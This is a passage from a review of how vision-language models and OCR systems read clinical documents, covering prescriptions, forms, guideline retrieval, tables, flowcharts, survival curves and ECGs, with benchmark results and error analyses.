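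Results for vision-language models are less favorable on lab reports than in the ultrasound study. *MedRepBench* tested open models available in mid-2025 on 1,900 Chinese laboratory and examination reports. The vision-language models did worse with the image alone than when they also had OCR text. The two studies differ in language and in task, since the models in *MedRepBench* had to extract and interpret the fields, while those in the ultrasound study only had to copy the page. Perhaps the OCR text helped because the models no longer had to read the fields from the image as well as interpret them.

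*Analysis of Blood Report Images Using General Purpose Vision-Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic about explaining photographed blood tests to patients, but its evidence is weak. It measured how similar the models' answers were to each other and found an average similarity of 0.803, where 1 means identical meaning. Similar answers can still be wrong, because several models can misread the same faint digit. Two explanations can also use almost the same words and differ only in the potassium value.

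### Handwriting and drug names

Conventional OCR falls furthest behind when the text is handwritten. Hsu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini their scanned cognitive tests either as images or as text extracted by Tesseract, an OCR program. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a test of memory and thinking, the model got 97.5% of the scores right from the images and 15.2% from the extracted text.

Vision-language models still read handwriting less accurately than print. Hsu and colleagues cite their own earlier study of death certificates, in which such models extracted the immediate cause of death correctly 86.3% of the time overall but 75.7% when it was handwritten. Nicora, Bellazzi and Quaglini (2026), in *Evaluating Open and Accessible Visual Language Models for Optical Character Recognition*, tested three open models on 80 phone photos of forms from an Italian stroke trial. The best model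 for each task identified 91% of the form titles, but only 75% of the handwritten dates and 53% of the handwritten record numbers. A wrong record number is a serious error because it can attach even correctly read data to another participant.

Prescriptions combine handwriting with drug names, which are often unfamiliar words that are hard to predict from the rest of the sentence. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four large commercial models on 200 handwritten prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India, with three runs per image. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6 and Gemini 4, but the four tested models are far more capable than the small open ones used in most studies of medical scans.

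| Model | Score on medicines | Score on rest of sheet | Blank fields filled in | Hard-to-read fields left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.8% | 77.8% | 7.4% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1% | 78.9% | 17.1% | 19.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49.5% | 78.9% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.1% | 75.6% | 20.7% | 19.9% |

A model scored higher for finding what was on the sheet and lower for adding anything else. Medicines scored lower than the rest partly because a medicine entry had to be right to earn any credit, while a diagnosis or clinic name with a small spelling error earned most of it. Even so, a score below 60% on medicines is far too low for unsupervised use.

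The last two columns show opposite mistakes, filling in blank fields and leaving readable ones empty. Claude Opus 5 filled in about a fifth of the fields that were blank on the page. All four models left empty roughly a fifth or more of the hard-to-read fields, although human annotators had read them. The two models that attempted the most hard-to-read fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, also filled in the most blank ones, which suggests that they are more likely to answer in general rather than good at detecting whether a field contains text.

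The models also produced between 0.7 and 1.0 invented medicines or wrong active ingredients per prescription. According to Somil and colleagues, most were wrong ingredients for a real brand. Indian prescriptions usually give only the brand name, so the model has to supply the ingredient from its training data, and a sharper photo wouldn't prevent these errors. The finished table lists that ingredient beside a transcribed dose without marking which of them came from the page, so a pharmacist can't tell from the table.

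Most studies of clinical OCR use private records, so other researchers can't repeat them with a newer model. *ClinOCR-Bench* (Hsu, Zhou and Roberts, 2026) provides a public set of 384 realistic scans with no protected patient information, released in July 2026. The pages are in six groups: normal scans, handwriting, poor quality, rotation, tables and mixtures of faults. A hospital can therefore look up results for the kind of page it receives instead of relying on an average. The split between training and test pages also takes form templates into account, presumably so that a model can't score well just by learning a form's layout.

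### Checkboxes and table rows

The meaning of a tick depends on its position, which plain OCR text often loses. On the ADHD questionnaires, parents and teachers mark a number from 0 to 3 for each behavior. GPT-5.4-mini got 67.1% of the answers right from Tesseract's OCR text and 97.5% from the page images. GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, got 80.2% from the same images and instructions, so results on forms can go out of date quickly.

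*A Multimodal Pipeline for Clinical Data Extraction* (Schäfer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compares OCR with a vision-language model for reading paper forms. Staff at a German university hospital use the forms to report reactions to blood transfusions, ticking up to 24 findings and 13 suspected diagnoses. The researchers built two versions of a system, both of which used a detection program to locate the checkboxes. In the first, PaddleOCR read the label beside each filled box, and the software chose the closest entry from a fixed list. In the second, the vision-language model, Pixtral Large, received the list and a picture of the whole checkbox area.

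On 387 reports from 2017 to 2024, the version with the vision-language model averaged 92.0% accuracy, and the OCR version 85.2%. The difference was larger on 24 forms with faint, corrected or ambiguous marks, where the vision-language version got 21 right and the OCR version 16. But the vision-language version still missed about 11% of the ticked findings, and about 7% of the findings it listed weren't ticked. Schäfer and colleagues saw no case where it recorded a severe reaction as mild.

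The transfusion forms also carry barcodes for the blood products. Each barcode number includes a check digit, which software can recalculate to detect a misread digit, but ticks and handwritten doses have no similar check.

Phone photos may be harder to read. In the stroke-trial study by Nicora and colleagues, the best of the three models got 80% of the checkboxes right. But that study used smaller models and different forms, so the lower figure may have little to do with the photos.

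Some checkbox errors are more serious than others, but a model's accuracy doesn't reflect the difference. On a dental hospital's questionnaire, a wrong answer about penicillin allergy lowers accuracy by the same amount as a wrong answer about a previous hospital stay, but only the allergy error could lead a dentist to prescribe a drug that the patient can't safely take.

Hsu and colleagues attributed 4.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors on the ADHD forms to reading the wrong row. In a list of medicines, the same mistake could give one drug the dose of the next. It is difficult to catch automatically because the wrong value is on the page, so a check that only searches the scan for "50 mg" would find it. A page scanned upside down also made the extraction worse, and in one case the model left out a side-effect rating that was clearly marked.

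In the free-text part of these forms, GPT-5.4-mini found 97% of the comments that parents and teachers had written, but about a quarter of the comments it returned came from forms where the annotators had found none. If a system is tuned to miss nothing, someone may need to remove the comments it wrongly adds.

### From a misread value to a recommendation

A transcription error becomes harder to notice as it moves through a system. Suppose the woman with heart failure already takes bisoprolol 2.5 mg a day, but a vision-language model transcribes the dose as 7.5 mg because a fold in the faxed letter makes the 2 look like a 7. Only one character is wrong, or 0.1% of a 1,000-character page.

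The model then writes a summary stating that she takes bisoprolol 7.5 mg daily. Another program copies the dose into her medication list, where it looks like any entry a pharmacist typed, and readers can no longer see the fold. A month later she has a slow pulse, which bisoprolol can cause. Using the list, the model suggests halving the dose to 3.75 mg. This would be reasonable for the listed dose, but it would raise the dose she actually takes by half.

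An alert for doses above 10 mg, the usual maximum in heart failure, would have flagged the earlier error of 12.5 mg but not 7.5 mg, which is a normal dose. The doctor could catch the 7.5 mg error by asking the patient or opening the fax, but the list gives her no particular reason to do either.

Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, traced part of such a chain. The system ran on a phone in three main stages. PaddleOCR read a photographed prescription, a very small language model picked out the medicines, and a set of rules removed any that the OCR text didn't support. The phone then suggested the remaining medicines to the user as possible reminders. Jayaraman saved the photos and OCR text, then ran the same input through different versions of the system to find which stage lost each medicine.

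The test used 49 photos of 15 invented prescriptions, which gave the system 76 chances to report a medicine. The system reported six, all from typed sheets. It missed all 45 on the handwritten sheets, and a better language model would have done little to help, because in 43 of these cases the model never received the medicine in readable form. Better OCR would have done little for the typed sheets, where 22 of the 25 misses happened after the model had received the medicine in readable form, mostly because it picked the wrong text from the page.

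Much of the trouble with handwriting arose because the software cut out each line as an upright rectangle, which made the OCR program read sloping lines as blank. Jayaraman corrected the cropping and replaced the language model with a larger vision-language model that read the lines again from the image. The new version found all 31 typed medicines and 20 of the 45 handwritten ones, but took 61 seconds per photo instead of about 12.

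In the original system, the rules cut the number of suggested medicines that weren't on the prescriptions from 45 to one, and removed no correct medicine. The 45 included clinic names that the model had taken for drugs.

However, one rule introduced new errors. It replaced the model's frequency and duration with numbers from within 50 characters of the drug's name, which could belong to the next drug on a prescription with several lines. In the versions that Jayaraman compared, this rule introduced seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named medicines. The exact figures may not carry over to other systems, since one person wrote all the handwritten sheets and the new version was not tested on a separate set of prescriptions.

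Tests of the later stages often start from clean text, which hides such errors. *MedStruct-S* (2026) instead tests field extraction on clinical reports converted by a commercial OCR program, with the program's errors left in, so models have to handle the faulty text that a real system would pass on. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) tests how OCR errors affect document search and the answers based on it, using 1,261 PDFs from seven fields, including law and finance but not medicine. Neither these tests nor Jayaraman's cover treatment recommendations, so it is still unknown how often a misread dose on a fax changes what a doctor prescribes.

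## Retrieving and reading guideline pages, tables and figures

In the spironolactone example, the doctor supplied the right guideline page herself. More often, a clinician types a question and software must find the page. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software fetches relevant passages or pages from a collection and gives them to the model, which then answers. Such a system can fetch the wrong page or misread the right one.

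### How splitting breaks tables and flowcharts

Most RAG systems search text. They extract the words from each PDF and split them into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector that represents its meaning, and the system returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's.

A table row often loses its meaning when a document is split into passages, while a paragraph usually stays clear because its sentences make sense on their own. Suppose a dosing table lists drugs down the side and potassium ranges across the top. The row for spironolactone contains only "25 mg" and "do not start", and a reader needs the headings to know which one applies. Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, describe how a split can leave a dose in one passage and its column heading in another. In their simplest test system, each passage had 500 characters and shared 50 with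 its neighbor, which is too little overlap to carry a table's headings into the next passage.

Splitting a guideline into passages can also separate reference ranges from their labels. A range of 3.5–5.0 is useless in a passage without "potassium" and "mmol/L", and a range for adults can end up next to the label for children. Flowcharts lose information before the text is split, because both text extraction and OCR drop the arrows.

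Page-image retrieval skips extracting the text and cutting it into pieces. The software stores each page as a picture, searches the pictures and gives the best matches to a vision-language model, so headings and arrows stay in place. Tables that continue on the next page without repeating their headings are still a problem, as are flowcharts that run over several pages.

### Late interaction

A guideline page may cover several drugs, and a single vector for the whole page would blend them together. Late interaction, a scoring method common in page-image search, keeps many vectors per page instead, roughly one for each patch of the picture, and one for each word or part of a word in the question. The score matches each question vector to its most similar patch and averages the results:

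score = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> (*q*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>m</sub> are the question vectors, *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>n</sub> are the patch vectors, and the dot product *q*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub> is higher when two vectors are more alike. The interaction is "late" because the software encodes all the pages in advance and compares them with the question only at the end.

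Take a question with two vectors, "spironolactone" and "potassium", and two pages with three patches each. The similarities are invented.

| Page and patch | "spironolactone" | "potassium" |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing page: drug name | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Dosing page: potassium heading | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Dosing page: footer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Diet page: title | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Diet page: list of foods | 0.3 | 0.7 |
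| Diet page: advice | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The dosing page scores (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the diet page (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55, so the system returns the dosing page. If the system had first averaged each page's vectors into one, and done the same for the question, the diet page would have scored higher (0.45 versus 0.40) because all of it is about potassium.

Late interaction also works on text, and it can match passages that use different words. *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (2025) trained a late-interaction text retriever to match patient descriptions with medical imaging guidelines. In its example, a description that mentions dizziness and balance can match a guideline entry on a "vestibular disorder".

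### MedVRAG's search through journal pages

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, built a system called MedVRAG that searches journal articles as page images. It works in four steps:

1. Software renders about 350,000 pages from some 18,000 open-access articles as pictures. A page-image retriever, ColQwen2.5, encodes each page as about 103 vectors, and a small vision-language model writes a short summary of it. All this happens before anyone asks a question.
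2. When a question arrives, the system compares it with eight representative vectors per page to get a shortlist, then computes the full late-interaction score for the shortlisted pages. It keeps the best 2,000. This takes less than 30 milliseconds.
3. A language model reads the summaries of those 2,000 pages in eight batches, picks the best 25 from each batch, and ranks these 200 to select 100.
4. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, receives the ten highest-ranked page images and 20 summaries. It either answers or writes notes and a better search query, which starts a new round. In the third round it has to answer.

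One published example is a question about which side effect is most important to monitor in a woman with lupus who is starting hydroxychloroquine. The first search returned pages on the drug's uses and doses. The model then searched for retinal damage and eye screening, found a page with a table of monitoring intervals, and answered correctly.

MedVRAG's score has a second term, which matches each patch to its most similar question vector and averages the similarities. This term penalizes pages that are mostly about something else. In the invented example, it is 0.60 for the dosing page and 0.70 for the diet page, so the dosing page's lead shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20. The term could therefore also penalize a crowded guideline page where only one row answers the question.

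MedVRAG also shrinks pages before the model reads them. It renders them at 300 dots per inch, then limits each to about a million pixels. On an A4 page, a decimal point is then about 1.4 pixels wide, slightly narrower than with the older Claude models.

### How much the page images added

Chen, Shi and colleagues tested MedVRAG on four sets of text-only medical exam and research questions, adding one component at a time.

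| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 72.8% |
| Text passages, one round | 75.1% |
| Page images instead of text passages, one round | 76.1% |
| Page images, up to three rounds | 77.6% |
| Full system, with notes carried between rounds | 78.6% |

Retrieval and repeated searching account for most of the improvement. Replacing text passages with page images added one percentage point, but this was measured in a single run without confidence intervals, and a second run might give a different result. Page images helped most on PubMedQA, where the gain of 1.6 points amounts to eight questions out of 500.

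Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the page images. The page-image version also gave the model written summaries of the pages, which the text version lacked. The researchers didn't test the summaries alone, which would have separated the two effects. They also compared page images with only one text retriever, and a better one might have closed the gap.

To find out where page images helped, one researcher examined 100 US licensing-exam questions from the MedQA set that the full system answered correctly and the text version did not. The decisive evidence was in a table for 39 questions and in a figure or diagram for 20. For the other 41, it was in text whose layout mattered, such as a reference range printed beside a paragraph. This fits the idea that splitting breaks tables, but the full system also had extra rounds and notes, so the page images may not have helped with some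 of the 100.

The sample also excludes questions that the text version got right and the full system got wrong. The full system led by 4.6 points on MedQA, or about 59 of 1,273 questions. If it correctly answered at least 100 questions that the text version missed, it must also have missed at least 40 that the text version got right.

The researchers sorted the full system's remaining MedQA errors by main cause:

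- In 35.9%, the search found no relevant page.
- In 19.7%, the search found a relevant page but the summary filter dropped it.
- In 29.5%, the model had a relevant page and misinterpreted it.
- In 14.9%, a rewritten query drifted off the topic.

More than half of the errors therefore arose before the vision-language model had a relevant page to read. A filter that works from summaries of about 120 tokens may well drop a page that has the answer in one table cell, because the summary is unlikely to mention that cell.

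### Oph-Guid-RAG and eye guidelines

MedVRAG searches research articles, whereas a clinician usually wants a guideline. *Guideline-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Ophthalmic Clinical Decision Support* (Chen, Cui and Cao, 2026) describes Oph-Guid-RAG, which searches 7,001 page images from 305 guidelines on eye disease. It splits a complicated question into up to three parts and determines whether each part needs a guideline. If so, it rewrites that part as a search query, fetches pages and has GPT-5.2 discard the irrelevant ones. If no page remains, the model answers from its training alone. The system then merges the partial answers and attaches the pages used.

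The question in the published example covered dose adjustment, drug interactions and electrolytes. Two of these three parts ended up without a relevant page. The merged answer came with a guideline page that supported only one part of it.

Oph-Guid-RAG uses the same retriever as MedVRAG but averages each page's vectors into one. It therefore cannot use late interaction and may be prone to mistakes like the one in the potassium example.

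The test used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. A model applies the criteria, and scores normally run from 0 to 1. The researchers selected 78 conversations by searching for words such as "retina" and "glaucoma". Sixteen came from HealthBench's hard subset.

| Score | Oph-Guid-RAG | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 78, overall | 0.552 | 0.556 | 0.586 |
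| All 78, completeness | 0.461 | 0.501 | 0.531 |
| Hard 16, overall | 0.386 | 0.297 | 0.376 |
| Hard 16, accuracy | 0.658 | 0.596 | 0.529 |
| Hard 16, completeness | 0.048 | 0.097 | 0.114 |

Across all 78 conversations, the system was no better than GPT-5.2 without retrieval. On the hard conversations, it was more accurate but only half as complete. Incomplete advice can also be dangerous, for example if it gives the right dose but leaves out the follow-up visit.

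The rewriting step seems to be partly responsible, perhaps because a query about one drug or threshold retrieves a page on that point and little else. Without rewriting, completeness on the hard conversations rose to 0.160, although the overall score fell to 0.335. With only 16 conversations, a few answers could change any of these figures. The researchers did not test a version that searched the same guidelines as text, so the results can't show whether page images helped.

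### Page images against better text search

Lin and Du made that comparison and found that retrieval using page images did worse. They wrote 199 questions about 26 guidelines in English and Chinese, including a question on the radiation dose limit for the spinal cord, and measured how often each method found the page with the answer.

| Method | Right page ranked first | Right page in top five | Text in top five results (characters) |
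|---|---|---|---|
| Passages of 500 characters | 45.7% | 80.4% | 2,499 |
| Whole pages as text | 62.3% | 88.9% | 12,111 |
| Structured units | 66.8% | 87.9% | 3,222 |
| Page images (ColPali) | 33.2% | 49.7% | – |

A structured unit keeps a piece of the guideline together with its context. In a table, each row becomes a unit with its column headings attached, so the spironolactone row would read "potassium up to 5.0: 25 mg; above 5.0: do not start". The exact row or table was in the top five results for 74.7% of questions about tables, compared with 50.6% for the same OCR text without context.

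The poor result for page images may be largely due to language. Of the 199 questions, 85 were in Chinese, and ColPali's developers trained it on English documents. Lin and Du don't give its results by language, but ColPali found the right page for about 99 questions. If all of those were in English, its success rate on the English questions would be 87%, close to the 88.6% for structured units. ColPali is also an older retriever than the one in MedVRAG. These results are therefore weak evidence against page images in general, but they do show that text search works well when the software preserves table structure.

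Structured units did badly on flowcharts. Lin and Du converted arrows into searchable units for only one guideline, and the right element was in the top five results for two of the 15 flowchart questions. Retrieval also failed on a question comparing drug treatments for two types of lung cancer, because the answer was in two arms of a flowchart and no single unit covered both.

The best retriever also depends on the task. In *M3Retrieve*, Acharya, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested ten retrievers with queries that combine words and a medical image. The scores below are for five of those retrievers. They run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant items appear near the top of the first ten results.

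| Retriever | How it works | Passage about a figure | Summary of a patient's query | Related image | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 38.1 | 18.2 | – | 11.5 |
| NV-Embed | Text vectors | 43.3 | 89.7 | – | 11.0 |
| MM-Embed | Text and image vectors | 45.5 | 76.3 | 29.5 | 9.9 |
| MedImageInsight | Medical image and text vectors | 28.1 | 22.5 | 43.5 | 1.6 |
| FLMR | Late interaction, text and images | 24.8 | 21.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

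In *M3Retrieve*, using the image helped a little in finding the passage about a figure. A retriever that ignored the image did best at finding summaries, and plain word matching did best at finding similar cases. FLMR scored poorly on every task even though it uses late interaction, so that scoring method alone doesn't make a good retriever. *M3Retrieve* searches text passages and medical images rather than pictures of pages, so its results don't show which method suits guidelines.

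### Reading tables

Once the system has the right page, the model still has to read it. There seems to be no published accuracy figure for printed dosing tables in guidelines, so the evidence comes from other tables. Somil and colleagues reported low scores on medicines, but those prescriptions were handwritten, so the scores are a poor guide to accuracy on printed tables.

*DenTab* (2026) tested models on printed tables from real dental cost estimates. The best model answered 73.2% of questions about the table images correctly. When the researchers replaced the images with the correct table text, scores rose considerably, most of all on questions that only required looking something up. The models had therefore failed many of these questions because they misread the table. Most of the remaining errors were on questions that needed several steps of reasoning across the table.

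*MERIT* (2026) classifies the errors that models make on table images. A model may misread a cell, take a value from the wrong row, column or header, or overlook a color. It may also misunderstand the question, or read everything correctly and then calculate wrongly. In one example, a model missed a row and concluded that the value wasn't listed. The same mistake with a dosing table could lead a doctor to believe that a guideline has no advice on a drug.

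Reading the wrong column of a table can be a more serious error than misreading a digit. Heart-failure guidelines often list a drug's starting dose and target dose side by side. For bisoprolol, these are typically 1.25 mg and 10 mg a day, so a model that reads the target dose as the starting dose would recommend eight times the right dose for a new patient. The answer would still be a real dose of the right drug from the right page. A model can also get the units wrong, because many tables print them only in the heading.

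### Following flowcharts

A flowchart consists of boxes, arrows and conditions on the arrows. Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline2Graph*, tested how well software could reconstruct all three from a US guideline on prostate cancer. Human reviewers counted 32 boxes and 56 arrows in the guideline.

| Method | Boxes found (of 32) | Arrows found (of 56) | Arrows produced | Produced arrows that were correct |
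|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2KG | 14 | 1 | 88 | 1 |
| AutoKG | 25 | 9 | 46 | 9 |
| *Guideline2Graph* | 30 | 49 | 71 | 49 |

All three methods used the same vision-language model. AutoKG found most of the boxes but few of the arrows, so its output would list the treatments without showing who should get them. Doc2KG and AutoKG were not designed for clinical flowcharts, so their low scores don't prove that the model can't follow arrows. The new method splits the guideline where one decision process ends and another begins, records the entry and exit points of each part, and builds each part outward from its entry points. It then merges boxes that appear more than once.

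The new method found 87.5% of the arrows, but 22 of the 71 arrows it produced did not match any in the reviewers' version. A false arrow could lead to a patient receiving a treatment that the guideline does not recommend for them. The test covered only one guideline, so researchers would need to repeat it on others before relying on these rates.

A model can also lose the conditions attached to a treatment when it reads a flowchart. *MedGUIDE* (2025) includes instructions for converting screenshots of cancer flowcharts into nested text while keeping every branch and footnote. In its example, from a leukemia guideline, one treatment is for patients who have a first relapse within six months of a particular drug combination and have not had an anthracycline, a type of chemotherapy. A model could copy the treatment correctly but omit the six-month limit, and its answer would then apply to patients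 on another branch.

Training a model on medical data won't necessarily improve how it reads flowcharts or graphs. *MedPMC* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides 11 million captioned medical images from journal articles for training models, but deliberately excludes plots, graphs, tables and conceptual diagrams. A model trained further on this collection would get better at recognizing skin lesions and tissue samples but gain little practice with the figures that report trial results.

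### Survival curves and forest plots

A survival curve, or Kaplan-Meier curve, plots the estimated share of patients still alive, or still free of some event, over time as a line that falls in steps. Most studies of reading these curves aim to reconstruct the data behind them, using systems that combine a vision-language model with measuring software.

In *StochIKM* (2026), GPT-5 finds the axes, traces the survival curve by its color and converts pixels into times and survival rates. Image resolution limits the precision. The system can time a drop in the curve to within about one pixel column and read its height to within about half the thickness of the line. If 60 months span 600 pixels, the time is accurate to about 0.1 months. If 0% to 100% survival spans 400 pixels and the line is four pixels thick, the survival rate is accurate to about half a percentage point.

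Misreading the axes can cause much larger errors. Some published plots start the vertical axis at 50% to make a difference easier to see. A point halfway up such a plot means 75% survival, but a model that reads the axis as starting at zero would report 50%. A model that reads months as years would overstate every time on the curve by a factor of 12.

*KMGen* (2026), which has a model write and run code to trace each survival curve, identifies a misplaced plot frame as the main source of systematic error. A dashed line marking median survival can also distort the traced curve. The model's instructions include checks that the curve starts at 100% and never rises. These would catch some misplaced frames, but a curve whose time axis was read in years instead of months would pass both checks.

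Axes and printed numbers seem easier to read. *KM-GPT* (2025) reports 100% accuracy on axis ranges, tick intervals and the table of patients at risk below the plot, in tests on artificial plots. The software failed to process two plots, where it misread or only partly extracted the curves or axes.

For graphs in general, *Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots* (Polak and Morgan, 2025) found that over 90% of the points its method extracted were real, with position errors of about 5% or less. That may be good enough in materials science, the field the paper comes from. If the error is 5% of the axis, it would be five percentage points on a survival curve, which is as large as the benefit of some cancer drugs. *RESOLVE-IPD* (2025) warns that errors in reading the curve can carry through to the estimated treatment effect. It extracts the lines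 from the PDF's drawing instructions instead of from pixels, which works only if the publisher stored the plot as lines rather than as a picture.

These results come from multi-step systems, several of which check their own measurements. A doctor who pastes a curve into a chat and asks for five-year survival may get a quick visual estimate instead, and the published error rates don't apply to such estimates.

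A forest plot shows the results of several trials, one per row. A marker shows each trial's estimated effect, a horizontal line shows its uncertainty, and a diamond shows the combined result. There seem to be no published accuracy figures for reading printed forest plots. *AutoForest* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the opposite task, extracting results from full articles to draw a new plot.

Forest plots for ratios usually have a logarithmic axis, so a model that assumes a linear scale would read a marker halfway between 0.5 and 1 as 0.75 instead of about 0.71. Confusing the two sides of the line of no effect would be more serious, because a harmful treatment would then look beneficial. Many forest plots print the numbers beside each row, so a model can often read those instead of estimating positions.

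### Printed ECGs

An ECG printout is also a graph, but reading it requires measuring small intervals and comparing tracings from 12 leads, each recording the heart from a different angle. Early models could hardly do this. Seki, Kawazoe and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Performance of Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering*, gave three models 928 ECG images to sort into four categories. Each got about 30% right, roughly what it would have scored by always answering "normal". When ChatGPT did choose the right category, it often described the tracing wrongly.

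Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, asked six general-purpose models nine questions about each of 70 ECGs from a German heart ward. ChatGPT-5 did best, answering 493 of 630 questions correctly (78.3%). But based on the study's counts, a program that always gave the most common answer to each question would have got 497 right, because most findings were absent from most of the ECGs.

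Balanced accuracy corrects for this. For a yes/no question it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%. The six models scored between 50.1% and 61.8%. None found more than one of the nine cases of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. Each found at most two of the nine cases of delayed conduction between the heart's upper and lower chambers, and at most three of the 14 ECGs with signs of poor blood supply to the heart muscle.

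Confusion about paper speed doesn't seem to explain these results. German hospitals often print ECGs at 50 mm per second, while 25 mm per second is standard in many countries, and a model that assumed the slower speed would double every interval. That error would produce false reports of delayed conduction, but the models mostly missed real delays. The prompt also stated the speed.

Akar, Kokulu and Sert used newer models on a more urgent task in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a test from February 2026. They showed ECGs from 36 patients, 24 of whom had a blocked coronary artery, to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, ten emergency physicians and Queen of Hearts, a neural network trained specifically to detect such blockages. The language models' figures are majority votes over five runs, and the physicians' are majority votes over five readers.

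| Reader | Blockages found (of 24) | False alarms (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 4 |
| Emergency specialists | 16 | 1 |
| Emergency residents | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 1 |

ChatGPT raised as few false alarms as the specialists but missed three more blockages, a difference too small to mean much with 36 ECGs. The gap between the two language models and Queen of Hearts is clearer. The language models also gave different answers when asked again about the same ECG. Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, so a doctor couldn't use it to decide which answers to check.

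The weakness also appears beyond these small samples. In *CardioBench* (2026), a broader test of language models in heart care, the models did worst at ECG interpretation. The best model scored 20.15, while scores on other heart and blood-vessel images ranged from 35.19 to 51.68. Newer versions have replaced the general-purpose models that Soubh, Akar and their colleagues tested, and may do better.

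A model may appear to read ECGs better in a clinic than in these studies, because ECG machines usually print their own measurements and a suggested diagnosis on the page. Soubh and colleagues removed this text before the test. In *Coherent Interpretation of Entire Visual Field Test Reports* (2025), where the printed text remained, ChatGPT extracted the summary numbers from eye-test reports without an error but was notably worse at interpreting the map of the patient's vision on the same page. A correct reading of a full ECG printout may likewise come from the machine's text, and if that text is wrong, the model may repeat the mistake.

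## How models weigh the written case against the image

Most medical images come with text, such as the patient's history, an earlier report, a colleague's opinion or, on an ECG printout, the machine's diagnosis. This text affects what a reader expects to find in the image, and it can be wrong.

Doctors use clinical text too, so a model isn't necessarily making a mistake when the text changes its answer. It makes a mistake when it gives the text too much weight, and the right weight can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

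### The correct weight for each

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the image

The prior odds are the odds of a diagnosis before anyone looks at the image. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the image if the diagnosis is right, divided by its probability if the alternative is right. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which reflect both the history and the image.

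Suppose a man is short of breath and his doctor is deciding between heart failure and pneumonia. From the history, heart failure is four times as likely as pneumonia (odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%). The chest X-ray shows a pattern that is 20 times as common in pneumonia as in heart failure, so the likelihood ratio for heart failure is 1/20. The posterior odds of heart failure are 4 × 1/20 = 0.2, a probability of 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. A model that ignores the X-ray would still put heart failure at 80%.

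If the X-ray is less clear, the history should count for more:

| How strongly the X-ray favors pneumonia | Probability of heart failure |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no help) | 80% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 to 1 | 50% |
| 20 to 1 | 17% |
| 100 to 1 | 4% |

At 2 to 1, a model that answers "heart failure" is following the text against the image, and it is right to do so.

The likelihood ratio also depends on how well the reader interprets images. If a model reports the pneumonia pattern in 60% of patients with pneumonia but also in 30% of patients with heart failure, its reading favors pneumonia by only 2 to 1, even when the film would be obvious to a radiologist. A model that reads films this badly should usually follow the history. Training it to read films better would help, but telling it to give the image more weight could make its answers worse.

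The simple multiplication also assumes that the text and the image are independent evidence. A radiologist's preliminary note describes the same film the model receives, so the model counts the film twice if it treats the two as independent.

### How much an image adds to the text

Several research groups have given models the same cases with and without the image. The largest comparison uses the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, an online quiz with a picture, a question and five possible answers. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 945 of these cases and 69 longer ones. Every model became more accurate as the amount of informative text increased.

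The researchers also gave GPT-4V Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the text and the image separately. On the shortest questions, such as "What is the diagnosis?", the model relied on the image and did worse than the people who had taken the quiz. On the longest questions, which ran to 128 words, it did equally well without the image. The image helped most on questions of medium length, where the model did better with both text and image than with either alone. The human participants averaged 49% and did no better on questions with more text.

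*Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 newer cases from the same quiz, all with a description of the patient. The answers are public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

In *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis* (Agbareia, Omar and colleagues, 2024), doctors wrote descriptions for 100 images from a public library and left out obvious clues to the diagnosis to try to make the images matter more.

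*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 233 questions from Japan's board examination for radiologists, first with the images and then with the text alone.

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent models in these comparisons, on classifying chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. Half the X-rays were normal, so guessing would score 50%.

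| Study | Model | Text only | Text and image | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues | GPT-4V Turbo | 48% | 63% | 37% |
| Agbareia and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75% | 89% | – |
| Hirano and colleagues | o3 | 67% | 72% | – |
| Hirano and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 70% | – |
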